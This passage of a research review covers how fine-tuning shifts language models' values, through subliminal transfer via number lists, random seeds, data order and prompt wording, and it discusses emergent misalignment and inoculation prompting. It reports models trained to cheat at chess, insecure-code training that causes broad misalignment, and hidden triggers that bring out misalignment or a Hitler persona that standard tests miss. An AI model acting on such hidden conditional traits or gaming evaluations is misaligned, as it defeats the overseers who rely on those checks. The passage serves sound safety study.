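Feng and colleagues found that a preference can transfer slightly between large models from different families. They had a Qwen model with a preference for cats generate a million number lists, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

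So a shared model does not seem to be strictly required, but transfer through numbers is usually weak without one. Some of the remaining transfer may come from patterns that different models have in common. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as the first numbers in those lists. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. A preference can evidently affect how often a model writes certain numbers, and another model might show some of the same patterns.

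In a second method, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Every student in the Pythia comparison gained relative to its control, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. But this signal is much more direct than numbers, because it includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even where no bear appears in the text. In a variant that kept only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the comparison of probabilities cut the transfer sharply.

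### No reason to like dogs

In all the number experiments, the training data gives the student no reason to prefer the teacher's favorite animal. At most, the numbers are evidence that the teacher likes dogs, which isn't a reason for the student to like them.

Sometimes the student doesn't copy the teacher's attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat lovers named cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat haters in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students seem to have learned to bring up cats. This varies by subject, though. Students of teachers that hated the color crimson rarely named it as their favorite.

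A student can also gain a different trait more than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found this in 75% of 900 comparisons. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A developer who measured only the preference for emerald could miss most of the change.

The data contains no reasons for the shift, so the whole shift is drift, including $\bar{D}$, its average over all runs. A shift can therefore persist when the initialization changes, even if it isn't based on reasons.

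### From a verdict to a measurement

As with emergent misalignment, the verdict depends on which factor the developer varies and on the margin. A developer who kept the base model fixed would have seen the preference appear nearly every time, while one who also changed the initialization and the pretraining data order might have missed it or called it partly invariant.

The choice of fine-tuning method can also change whether a preference appears to transfer. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. Students named cats 3% of the time when all of their weights were trained, and 87% of the time when LoRA was used to train only the smallest possible set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from results like the first. However, Feng and colleagues got strong transfer with both methods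 when they used 500,000 lists, so the 3% result was mostly due to a lack of data.

It is more informative to report how much of the shift remains. Let

$$R = \frac{\text{average shift with the factor changed}}{\text{average shift with the factor unchanged}}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means the factor made no difference to the average, and an $R$ of 0 means the average shift disappeared. With the Pythia medians as a rough substitute for averages, the preference kept about 17% of its size when only the data order differed, 5% when only the initialization differed and 2% when both did. These figures are probably too high because the medians leave out the weak runs. For comparison, emergent misalignment kept about 48% of its size on average when Li and colleagues rewrote the harmful data in another format.

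A developer can use $R$ without choosing a single cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of drift shifts but only 5% of improvements keep less than a fifth of their size under a new initialization. If she began with even odds that a shift was an improvement, a result in that range should lower her confidence to 9%. Suppose also that 30% of each keep between half and four-fifths of their size. A result in that range should not change her confidence.

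These experiments can't provide the real numbers, because they include no improvements to compare with the drift. They also test preferences for animals, with a few tests on trees and colors, and most used very small models. Liking dogs is much simpler than having a view about how to treat them. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

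Larger models can pass on more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat at a chess game it couldn't otherwise win, then trained students on number lists it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Teacher and students had the same base model, so this result doesn't show how much a tendency to cheat depends on initialization.

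The fish-farm developer should still find out who wrote her training examples. If an earlier version of her own model wrote them, and that version already cared about fish, some of the new concern could have come through patterns unrelated to the arguments. She could give the same arguments to a model from another family that shows no particular concern for fish, have it write new examples, and retrain her model on those. If the shift fell from +0.12 to +0.02, the arguments probably caused little of the original shift.

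## Changing the random seed or the order of the data

Biologists face a problem similar to the fish-farm developer's. A gene can become common because it helps its carriers survive and reproduce, which is selection, or because its carriers happened to have more offspring, which is random drift. One population is often not enough to tell which happened. Comparing several separate populations makes it easier, because selection changes the gene's frequency in the same direction in all of them, while drift makes the gene more common in some and rarer in others, so its average frequency hardly changes. Retraining a model with several seeds relies on the same comparison.

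### Selection and random drift in training

A five-week project on two small language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, applied these ideas to models that help produce their own training data. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In a typical round of later training, a model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge model kept the two it preferred, and the first model trained on those.

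Biologists predict the effect of selection from how much individuals vary and how closely a trait goes along with success. The equivalent rule for the judge's choices is

$$\bar{v}_{\text{kept}} \approx \bar{v}_{\text{pool}} + \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}.$$

Here $\bar{v}_{\text{pool}}$ is the average value score of all six answers and $\bar{v}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average for the two the judge keeps. The spread is the standard deviation of the six scores, and the agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Suppose the pool averages 0.40 for risk-taking, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.50. The predicted average for the kept answers is then 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.55.

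Biologists usually include a third factor for how strict the selection is. When the judge picks the best two of six answers, this factor is about 0.95 if the judge's preferences follow a bell curve, so leaving it out makes little difference. If all six answers are equally risky, the spread is 0 and the judge can't change anything by choosing among them. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to risk, the agreement is 0 and any change in that round is luck.

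Predicting that each model would move to the average of the kept answers gave an average error of 0.081 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Forecasts of the final score from first-round measurements alone were off by 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. Which answers the judge favored and how much the answers varied therefore predicted most of the movement in these runs.

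Chance still mattered a great deal in some cases. In one set of runs that differed only in the random seed, some rose and others fell. A judge's agreement depends on which answers it chooses from, and each round of training changes the answers the model writes next. A small random difference in an early round can therefore change what the judge favors later, so runs with different seeds can reach substantially different results.

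Comparing seeds is a good way to separate selection from random drift, but selection can happen without improvement. A judge that favors gambling will push most runs toward gambling. The drift claim covers any shift that better reasons don't explain, not just random ones, and a biased judge can reliably produce such shifts. If the judge in the fish-farm case preferred long answers, and long answers were more likely to mention the fish, concern for fish could rise under every seed.

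Changing the judge would be more informative. In one run, after the model's score had climbed near the top of the scale for risk, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always favored the least risky answer, and the score fell. This was a single experiment on small models, but it suggests that the choice of judge can move a value in either direction.

### How much single runs differ

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes the variation between seeds more fully. It studies cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment more than values, although some, such as favoring one's own group, come close to being values. The researchers fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and measured 32 biases. For most of these, a model answers a neutral version of a question and a version with an irrelevant addition, such as an unrelated number. Scores run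 from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the addition made no systematic difference and a negative score means that it had the opposite of its usual effect on people.

Some of the larger effects varied a lot between seeds:

| Model | Bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Framing (swayed by how a choice is described) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo | Status quo (prefers things as they are) | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
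| T5 | In-group (favors its own group) | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| T5 | Endowment (overvalues what it owns) | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.18 |

Many other biases stayed close to zero under every seed. But a developer who trained OLMo only with the first seed would have concluded that it leans strongly against the status quo, and one who used only the third would have concluded the opposite. The usual benchmarks would not have revealed this difference. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the three OLMo runs scored within 0.01 of one another, as did the three T5 runs.

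Averaging over seeds recovered a more stable pattern. The researchers compared their averages with the published versions of the same models, which other teams had fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Across the biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, and the averages broadly agreed with the published models on about two-thirds of the biases. The researchers take this as evidence that changing the seed mostly affects how a model expresses a bias rather than the underlying tendency.

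Those correlations are moderate, and the averages could still be far from a particular model's score. The published T5 model scored 0.90 for in-group bias, while the average over the three new seeds was 0.19. Differences in training may also have contributed to this gap, since the researchers trained added weights instead of the whole model and used a smaller sample of T5's data. But the published model is also a single run, and an average predicts a single run's score poorly when runs differ this much.

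### A stable average and a stable model

An average becomes more reliable as the developer adds runs. If the value shift has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the average over $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The variation between individual runs stays at $\sigma$ however many she trains. Suppose a training set raises the score for concern about animals by 0.10 on average and $\sigma$ is 0.15. After 100 runs, she would know the average to within about 0.03. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a quarter of the runs would still have made the model *less* concerned about animals.

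Users get the model from only one of those runs. The developer can measure that model's score directly, but she can't assume it is as stable as the average across runs. If the model's shift is +0.30 and the average is +0.10, the examples may explain the first 0.10, but the other 0.20 came from the seed. Releasing the run with the highest score makes this worse, because that is the run whose score the seed raised the most. It could still be a better model, but the stable average would not be evidence of that.

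A stable average therefore supports a claim about the training data and method, but it supports a claim about the released model only if the individual runs agree, or at least if that model is close to the average. The number of seeds to run in either case depends partly on the cost of training.

### Where the stable part comes from

Agreement between seeds also doesn't show whether a result comes from the fine-tuning data or the pretrained model, because the runs share both. To separate the two, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* fine-tuned OLMo on the Tulu-2 dataset and T5 on the Flan dataset, then swapped the datasets, using three seeds for each combination.

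They then checked whether the models' patterns of bias grouped better by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data. On a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. The pretrained model clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is low, so much of the variation fits neither grouping.

The clearest case is a measure of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning, all six OLMo runs scored below zero, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 runs scored above zero, from 0.06 to 0.11. Within each model, the sign of the score was the same for every seed and both datasets, but the two models had opposite signs.

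Subtracting the model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't remove this influence, because the tendency hardly showed until fine-tuning brought it out. A developer who saw the same shift under every seed might credit the arguments in her examples when the cause was a quirk of the pretrained model. The shift also wasn't an improvement. The right amount of belief bias is fairly uncontroversially zero, and nearly every run ended further from zero than it started, although the T5 shifts are small.

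### Emergent misalignment under two seeds

Emergent misalignment seemed to depend very little on the seed in Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice. The results for insecure code are more mixed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, secure code, using two seeds. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them, and a judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment.

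Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code under both seeds. Three more were under one seed only, and the other seven showed no consistent effect. The gaps between the insecure and secure versions were as follows:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
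| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

All ten gaps are in the same direction, so "significant under one seed only" is a weaker disagreement than it sounds. One result can fall just short of significance while another just reaches it. The seed did change the size of the gaps, by a factor of almost three in the last row.

The second seed also produced the larger gap in all five models. That could be luck, since one seed would produce the larger gap in all five about one time in 16 by chance. Data order could also be the cause, if each seed shuffled the examples the same way for every model.

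The result of the retraining test also depends on when training stops. The researchers looked for the last of the 40 training steps at which the insecure version of a model was not yet significantly worse than the secure one. For Qwen3-235B this was step 24 under the first seed and step 12 under the second. A developer who stopped at step 24 would have found the harm in one run and missed it in the other, although both runs had it by the end. If good shifts also appear at different times in different runs, some failures of the test will only mean that one run was slower.

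The training method also affects how much a seed matters. Liu and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how far they sided with Democrats over Republicans, and measured how much the score varied across three seeds. When models went from supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) to DPO, the preference-training method, the standard deviation was only 0.012 to 0.023. When they went to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it was 0.064 in two of the three models. The researchers suspect that the random sampling of answers caused the larger variation. A margin of 0.05 could therefore be generous for DPO but too strict for GRPO.

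### Why the order of the data can matter

In most of these experiments, a new seed changes several things at once, including the order of the examples. To study order alone, researchers have to show a model the same data in a different sequence. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives a formula for the simplest case, which is one training step on source A and one on source B:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left( H_B g_A - H_A g_B \right).$$

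The left side is the difference between the weights after A then B and the weights after B then A. The step size is $\eta$. Each gradient $g$ gives the direction and strength of a source's correction, and each $H$ describes how that correction changes as the weights move.

A made-up model with a single weight, which starts at 0, shows the effect of data order. Source A pulls the weight toward 1, and source B pulls it toward −1 three times as hard. With a step size of 0.1, A moves the weight to 0.10 and B then moves it to −0.23. In the other order, B moves it to −0.30 and A then moves it to −0.17. The data is the same in both cases, but the source that comes last has a little more influence.

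Real models keep a trace of the order of their training data. When two models had each taken one training step on each source, Sweeney's method could identify which model had seen which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace faded with further training. The sources were texts such as news, code and legal documents, so the result shows that order changes a model, but not whether it changes the model's values.

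### A difference in length that looked like an effect of order

*An Emergent Mirage* studied the effect of order using data that does bear on values. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in three phases, using 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One sequence was risky advice, then safe, then risky again (bad–good–bad), and the other was the reverse (good–bad–good).

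In the first sequence, the risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice realigned it. When the risky advice returned, the model stayed aligned. Going through misalignment and recovery seemed to have made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again, which would be a striking effect of order. A developer might even have tried to use this sequence to protect models from later misalignment.

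The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the bad–good–bad sequence was also short–long–short. After they rewrote the safe answers to match the risky ones in length, the resistance largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

The first result was therefore a real effect, but its explanation was wrong. Phases of training can differ in length, tone, vocabulary or the model that wrote the answers, as well as in content, and a comparison between phases includes all of these differences. A developer who runs only the original sequence can't detect the mistake by running more seeds, because the difference in length will be there under every seed.

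The two sequences also differ in their mix of advice. Bad–good–bad contains two rounds of risky advice and one of safe advice, while good–bad–good contains the reverse. A clean comparison would use the same examples the same number of times in both. The study covers one base model and doesn't mention repeating the runs with other seeds, so it is more useful as a warning about length than as a measurement of the effect of order.

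Answer length also distorts scores in work on skills. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which a model trains on the same two blocks of examples in either order, with the same number of steps and the same seed. For one pair of sources, putting the more useful one last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points over a random shuffle. But after training on two wordy sources, a model did badly on a fill-in-the-blank task whose answers average 1.4 words, because it wrote too much. Length could similarly distort a value score if a judge model penalizes brief answers for leaving out the animals.

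### Harmless tasks in a different order

Controlled studies of how fine-tuning order affects values are scarce. The nearest evidence comes mostly from research on safety training, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Compliance is narrower than a moral view, but it is closer to one than skill at filling in blanks is.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on models that learned a series of harmless tasks, such as coding and question answering, in different orders. Every order made the models comply with harmful requests more often than they did at the start. The final compliance rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% for a Llama model and from 57.9% to 76.2% for a Mistral model. Orders that ended with question answering produced the highest rates. For the Llama model, compliance after question answering was 10.4% when that task came first and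 averaged 47.7% when it came last.

The order in which a model learns harmless tasks is a good example of an arbitrary factor, since learning to code before or after learning to answer questions has no bearing on whether the model should help someone hurt people. Changing this order affected the size of the shift but not its direction.

The effect of data order can depend on the training method, so there is no simple rule about which task should come last. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Llama model on four datasets in two orders. With one baseline method, harmful compliance was 7.8% when SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, came last, and 15.5% when it came second. With another baseline, it was 15.5% when SQuAD came last and 12.8% when it came second. The paper's proposed method kept harmful compliance at about 1% in both orders.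 A training method can thus make a model nearly insensitive to order, so invariance to order may reflect the method more than the merits of what the model learned.

*OrthAlign* (2025) looks at first like another case in which order hardly matters. It trains a model separately to be harmless and to be helpful, and the average of the two scores was 79.59 with harmlessness first and 77.27 with helpfulness first. The separate scores tell a different story:

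| Order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |

Each goal did better when it came last, by 4.6 points for harmlessness and 9.3 for helpfulness. The average hid most of this because the two changes partly cancel. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a comparable effect near the end of pretraining, where the same safety text protected a model's refusals better when it came after ordinary web text than before it. A combined value score, such as ANIMA's overall score for animal welfare, could stay constant across orders while its parts change.

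How much the last data affects a model depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues started with models whose political leanings ranged from one extreme to the other and trained them further on new mixtures of opinion. A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely replaced the old leaning with whatever the new mixture favored, but after DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their original leanings. A developer who uses supervised fine-tuning should therefore worry most about the final training data, while one who uses DPO also has to consider the training that came before it.

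### Equal scores with different histories

Even models that end up with similar scores may not be alike. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that favored Democratic answers after two stages of training and tried to reverse those answers. In one attempt, they told the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican majority's answer. In another, they scaled down the changes that the last stage had made to the weights. The share of answers that flipped depended on how the model had leaned after the first stage:

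| Lean after first stage | Lean at the end | Flipped by an instruction | Flipped by weakening the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% |

The final scores within each group were only roughly equal, and the histories differed in their data as well as its order. Still, the gaps are large. The instruction almost never changed the answers of models that had started out Republican, but most of their Democratic answers disappeared when the researchers weakened the last stage.

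Two runs could therefore pass the retraining test with the same value score, even if the change is easier to undo in one than in the other. If the fish-farm developer trained one model with the animal examples first and another with them last, and both scored 0.72, she could ask each model the same questions again after a user has insisted that fish don't matter. She could also fine-tune both on a few hundred ordinary conversations and check whether their scores remain close.

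## Changing the wording of a prompt

A developer can reword the questions she uses to measure the model's values, which leaves the model unchanged, or she can reword the prompts in the training data, which may produce a different model. Only the wording of the training prompts could be an arbitrary training factor. But if the score depends heavily on how she words the questions, she may misjudge a value shift before she starts to vary the training.

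### Rewording the questions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one language model rewrite each dispute in 11 ways and had four others, including GPT-4.1, decide who was at fault. On a smaller sample, they also changed how they asked for the verdict.

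| Change | Example or description | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | In the system prompt, which comes before the user's message | 22.5% |
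| No instructions | Only the story | 55.0% |

When the models judged an identical text three times, their verdicts disagreed in about 8% of cases, so on average the surface edits flipped verdicts no more often than chance. GPT-4.1 may be an exception, since its verdicts on identical texts disagreed only 4% of the time but surface edits flipped 7%. The 55% figure is less certain than the others because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to convert into a verdict. Two people who converted a sample of this advice agreed on only 66% of it.

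Undecided models flipped more. The researchers measured indecision by asking a model about the same dispute up to 15 times and calculating the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers that gave verdict $k$ out of five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. A model that chose one verdict 12 times and another 3 times would score 0.31. The correlation between this measure and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, according to the main text (the abstract gives higher figures). Many flips therefore happen in cases that were already close, but even the highest correlation leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

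In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated material before a moral question without changing the question itself. They collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant distractors, half of them short stories and half images. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. The idea came from situationism, the view that people's moral behavior depends heavily on incidental circumstances, such as whether they can smell cinnamon rolls.

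In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding unpleasant stories to the prompt lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral option by 30 percentage points on average. At least 20 points of that drop must have come from adding any text at all, because no model's probability fell more than about 9 points further with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. The emotional tone mattered much more when a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday actions. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral stories.

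These are shifts in probability, so they don't always change the answer a user would see. On the longer Reddit disputes, the distractors still had an effect, but its direction varied between models.

### What a changing score shows

Let $V_w$ be the value score when the developer asks her questions in wording $w$. The value shift also depends on the wording:

$$D_w = V_w(\text{after training}) - V_w(\text{before}).$$

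If a wording raises the score by the same amount before and after training, it drops out of the difference. If training changes how the model responds to that wording, it doesn't. The following invented scores for concern about animals show both possibilities:

| Wording | Before training | Model A after training | Model B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
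| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Model A's score varies by 0.40 between wordings, but its shift is +0.12 under all three. Model B has the same average shift, but all of it comes from wording 1. A developer who used only wording 1 would report a shift of +0.36 for model B, and one who used only wording 2 would report none. Kaplan's method of asking each question in six rewritten forms would reveal this if the developer compares the shifts for each form as well as the average.

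Model A also shows why a varying score is not evidence of drift. Drift is a kind of value shift, and the original model's score already varied by 0.40 before any training. The variation might mean that the questions are poor, that the cases are close, or that the model has no settled view. If it has no settled view, a value shift may have little to change, but that is a fact about the starting model rather than an effect of training.

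### The same insecure code for a security class

In training data, changing the request can change the meaning of an answer that stays the same. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for students in a secure coding course. They found no broad harm in these models.

The reason for the request affects what a reader can infer about whoever wrote the code. If $a$ is the answer and $q$ is the request, the strength of the evidence for bad intent is the ratio

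$$L = \frac{P(a \mid q, \text{malicious})}{P(a \mid q, \text{well-meaning})}.$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would write insecure code 90% of the time, whether a customer asks for ordinary code or a teacher asks for flawed examples. Suppose a well-meaning programmer would do so 5% of the time for the customer, by mistake, and 90% of the time for the teacher. Then $L$ is 90/5 = 18 for the customer's request and 90/90 = 1 for the teacher's, so insecure code written for the teacher is no evidence of malice. Rewording either request without changing its meaning would not change $L$.

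This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, because a helpful character would not secretly sabotage a customer's program but might well write a bad example for a teacher.

The class framing is therefore not an arbitrary factor. A developer who treated it as one would correctly conclude that the harmful shift was drift, but by the same standard she would also reject good shifts. Suppose her training examples answer "How do I start a fish farm?" with a paragraph on how the fish will live and die. She then changes the question to "What would an animal welfare group say about my fish farm?" and keeps the answer. The paragraph now suggests only that the speaker can describe someone else's view, not that the speaker cares about fish. If the model's new concern disappeared after this change, that would not be evidence that the original shift was drift.

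The control training can cause misalignment that the standard questions don't detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with seven seeds of GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to those questions. When they added phrases like those in the training data, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles with such a phrase added, said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the added phrases, and GPT-4o trained on the class version gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with them.

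Learning only to help teachers would not explain why a model becomes sexist around them. At least in GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason seems to have removed most of the harm and made some of what remained depend on classroom language.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect on purpose. During training, the developer instructs the model to show an unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to a set of math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from these answers. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals.

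Tan and colleagues also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each example of insecure code. The resulting model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers to other questions. The same sentence had the same effect with the dataset of unpopular tastes, although that dataset contains nothing malicious. They think the security-class requests are a kind of inoculation too.

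Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to correct. When a model learns to predict a word, training pushes up that word's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.90, the factor is only 0.10, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

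Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this. Instructions that brought out a behavior more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behavior, so the comparison wasn't possible.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

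### Whether the model only learned the prompt

Researchers train an inoculated model with an instruction, then test it without that instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this mismatch alone can produce part of inoculation's effect. If the same sentence accompanies every training example, the model may learn to show a trait only when that sentence is present, even if the sentence is unrelated to the trait. This conditionalization, as they call it, can suppress the traits a developer wants as well as the ones she doesn't. When they trained with many rewordings of the instruction, the wanted traits came back, but the unwanted ones also grew stronger.

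Inoculated models often keep the trait, and other prompts can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data. When prompts had the same formatting as those 90 examples, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated new copies with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most copies rarely or never named Hitler without that sentence, but did so almost every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it 0% of the time under some seeds and up to 90% under others, so the seed, an arbitrary factor, affected which wordings triggered the persona.

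Conditionalization doesn't fully explain these results. If it did, an irrelevant fixed sentence should work as well as an inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention flaws in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than ones asking for the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remains even when the test includes the inoculation prompt, which should have brought the trait back in full if the model had merely tied the trait to the prompt.

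Both effects therefore seem real, in proportions that vary between experiments. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the problem by replacing the instruction with a removable set of weights that already has the unwanted trait. They discard these weights after training. The basic version of their method left fewer and weaker surprising triggers than prompts did.

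Because of conditionalization, the retraining test can miss a shift that is still there. Suppose two runs use different instructions in their training prompts, and only one of the resulting models shows more concern for fish on the standard questions. The other model may have learned the same concern but show it only when given its own training instruction. The developer can check by asking both models the questions with each instruction and with none.

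### A rule for equivalent wordings

It is reasonable to count a rewording as arbitrary only if independent readers judge it equivalent to the original. The readers shouldn't know how the models responded, because anyone who knows that a change had a large effect will look for a reason for it. For a training prompt, they should see both versions along with the answer and decide whether they would infer the same things about the speaker from each. For a test question, they should decide whether a fair judge could have any reason to answer the two versions differently.

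This rule is easy to apply to the security class, though other cases are harder. "Vulnerable code for my students" and "insecure samples for my course" are equivalent requests, but a request for ordinary code is not equivalent to either.

Readers may agree that two texts are equivalent and still miss a relevant difference. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten Reddit disputes and judged that all of them kept the core conflict. Yet the researchers acknowledge that changing the point of view can affect how much control a person seems to have over events, or how clear their intentions are, and that both can matter morally. A reader might also trust a neutral report more than the narrator's own version. The reviewers might have given a different answer if asked whether a fair judge could weigh the two texts differently.

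Tiny changes pose the opposite problem, because readers will probably pass them even when they have large effects. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's solution to a math problem was always correct, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

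Most readers would call those two sentences equivalent, so the rule would count the difference as sensitivity to an arbitrary factor. But "behave as if" is arguably a request for a belief, while "respond as if" is only a request for certain words. Instructions to *say* that the user was correct also worked poorly, which suggests that the model was responding to a real distinction rather than at random.

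How similar two prompts look to a person can also differ from how similarly a model processes them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts bring back a suppressed trait. They measured how similar each prompt was to the inoculation prompt, both in its text and in the activations it produced inside the model. Activation similarity predicted the return of emergent misalignment better than text similarity did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 in the smaller of two Qwen models. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations in the same model were 0.90 and −0.24. A separate program measured text similarity, so human readers might do better, but they can't see the activations either.

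The readers should judge whether a rewording is equivalent to the original. If the test used the model's activations instead, and counted only rewordings that the model already processed like the original, nearly every model would look invariant. Activations are more useful for choosing which rewordings to try. The most demanding test uses rewordings that readers consider equivalent but the model processes differently.

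The number of distinct prompts in a training set can also matter. Repeating one sentence 6,000 times is not equivalent to using 6,000 paraphrases of it, even though any single paraphrase may be equivalent to the original. Riché and Warncke's results changed when they replaced a repeated sentence with paraphrases. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, saw a similar effect when they inoculated most of a training set but not the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted trait. On average, the trait appeared less often in unrelated contexts if those clean examples had many different prompts than if they all had the same one. A developer who wants to test wording alone should therefore use the same number of distinct prompts in every run.

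## Training on a written account of good values

Most of the shifts in the earlier experiments were harmful, like emergent misalignment, or trivial, like a fondness for owls. The retraining test also needs shifts that developers intended and regard as improvements. Anthropic has tried to produce such shifts by training its Claude models on a written account of their intended values and the reasons for them.

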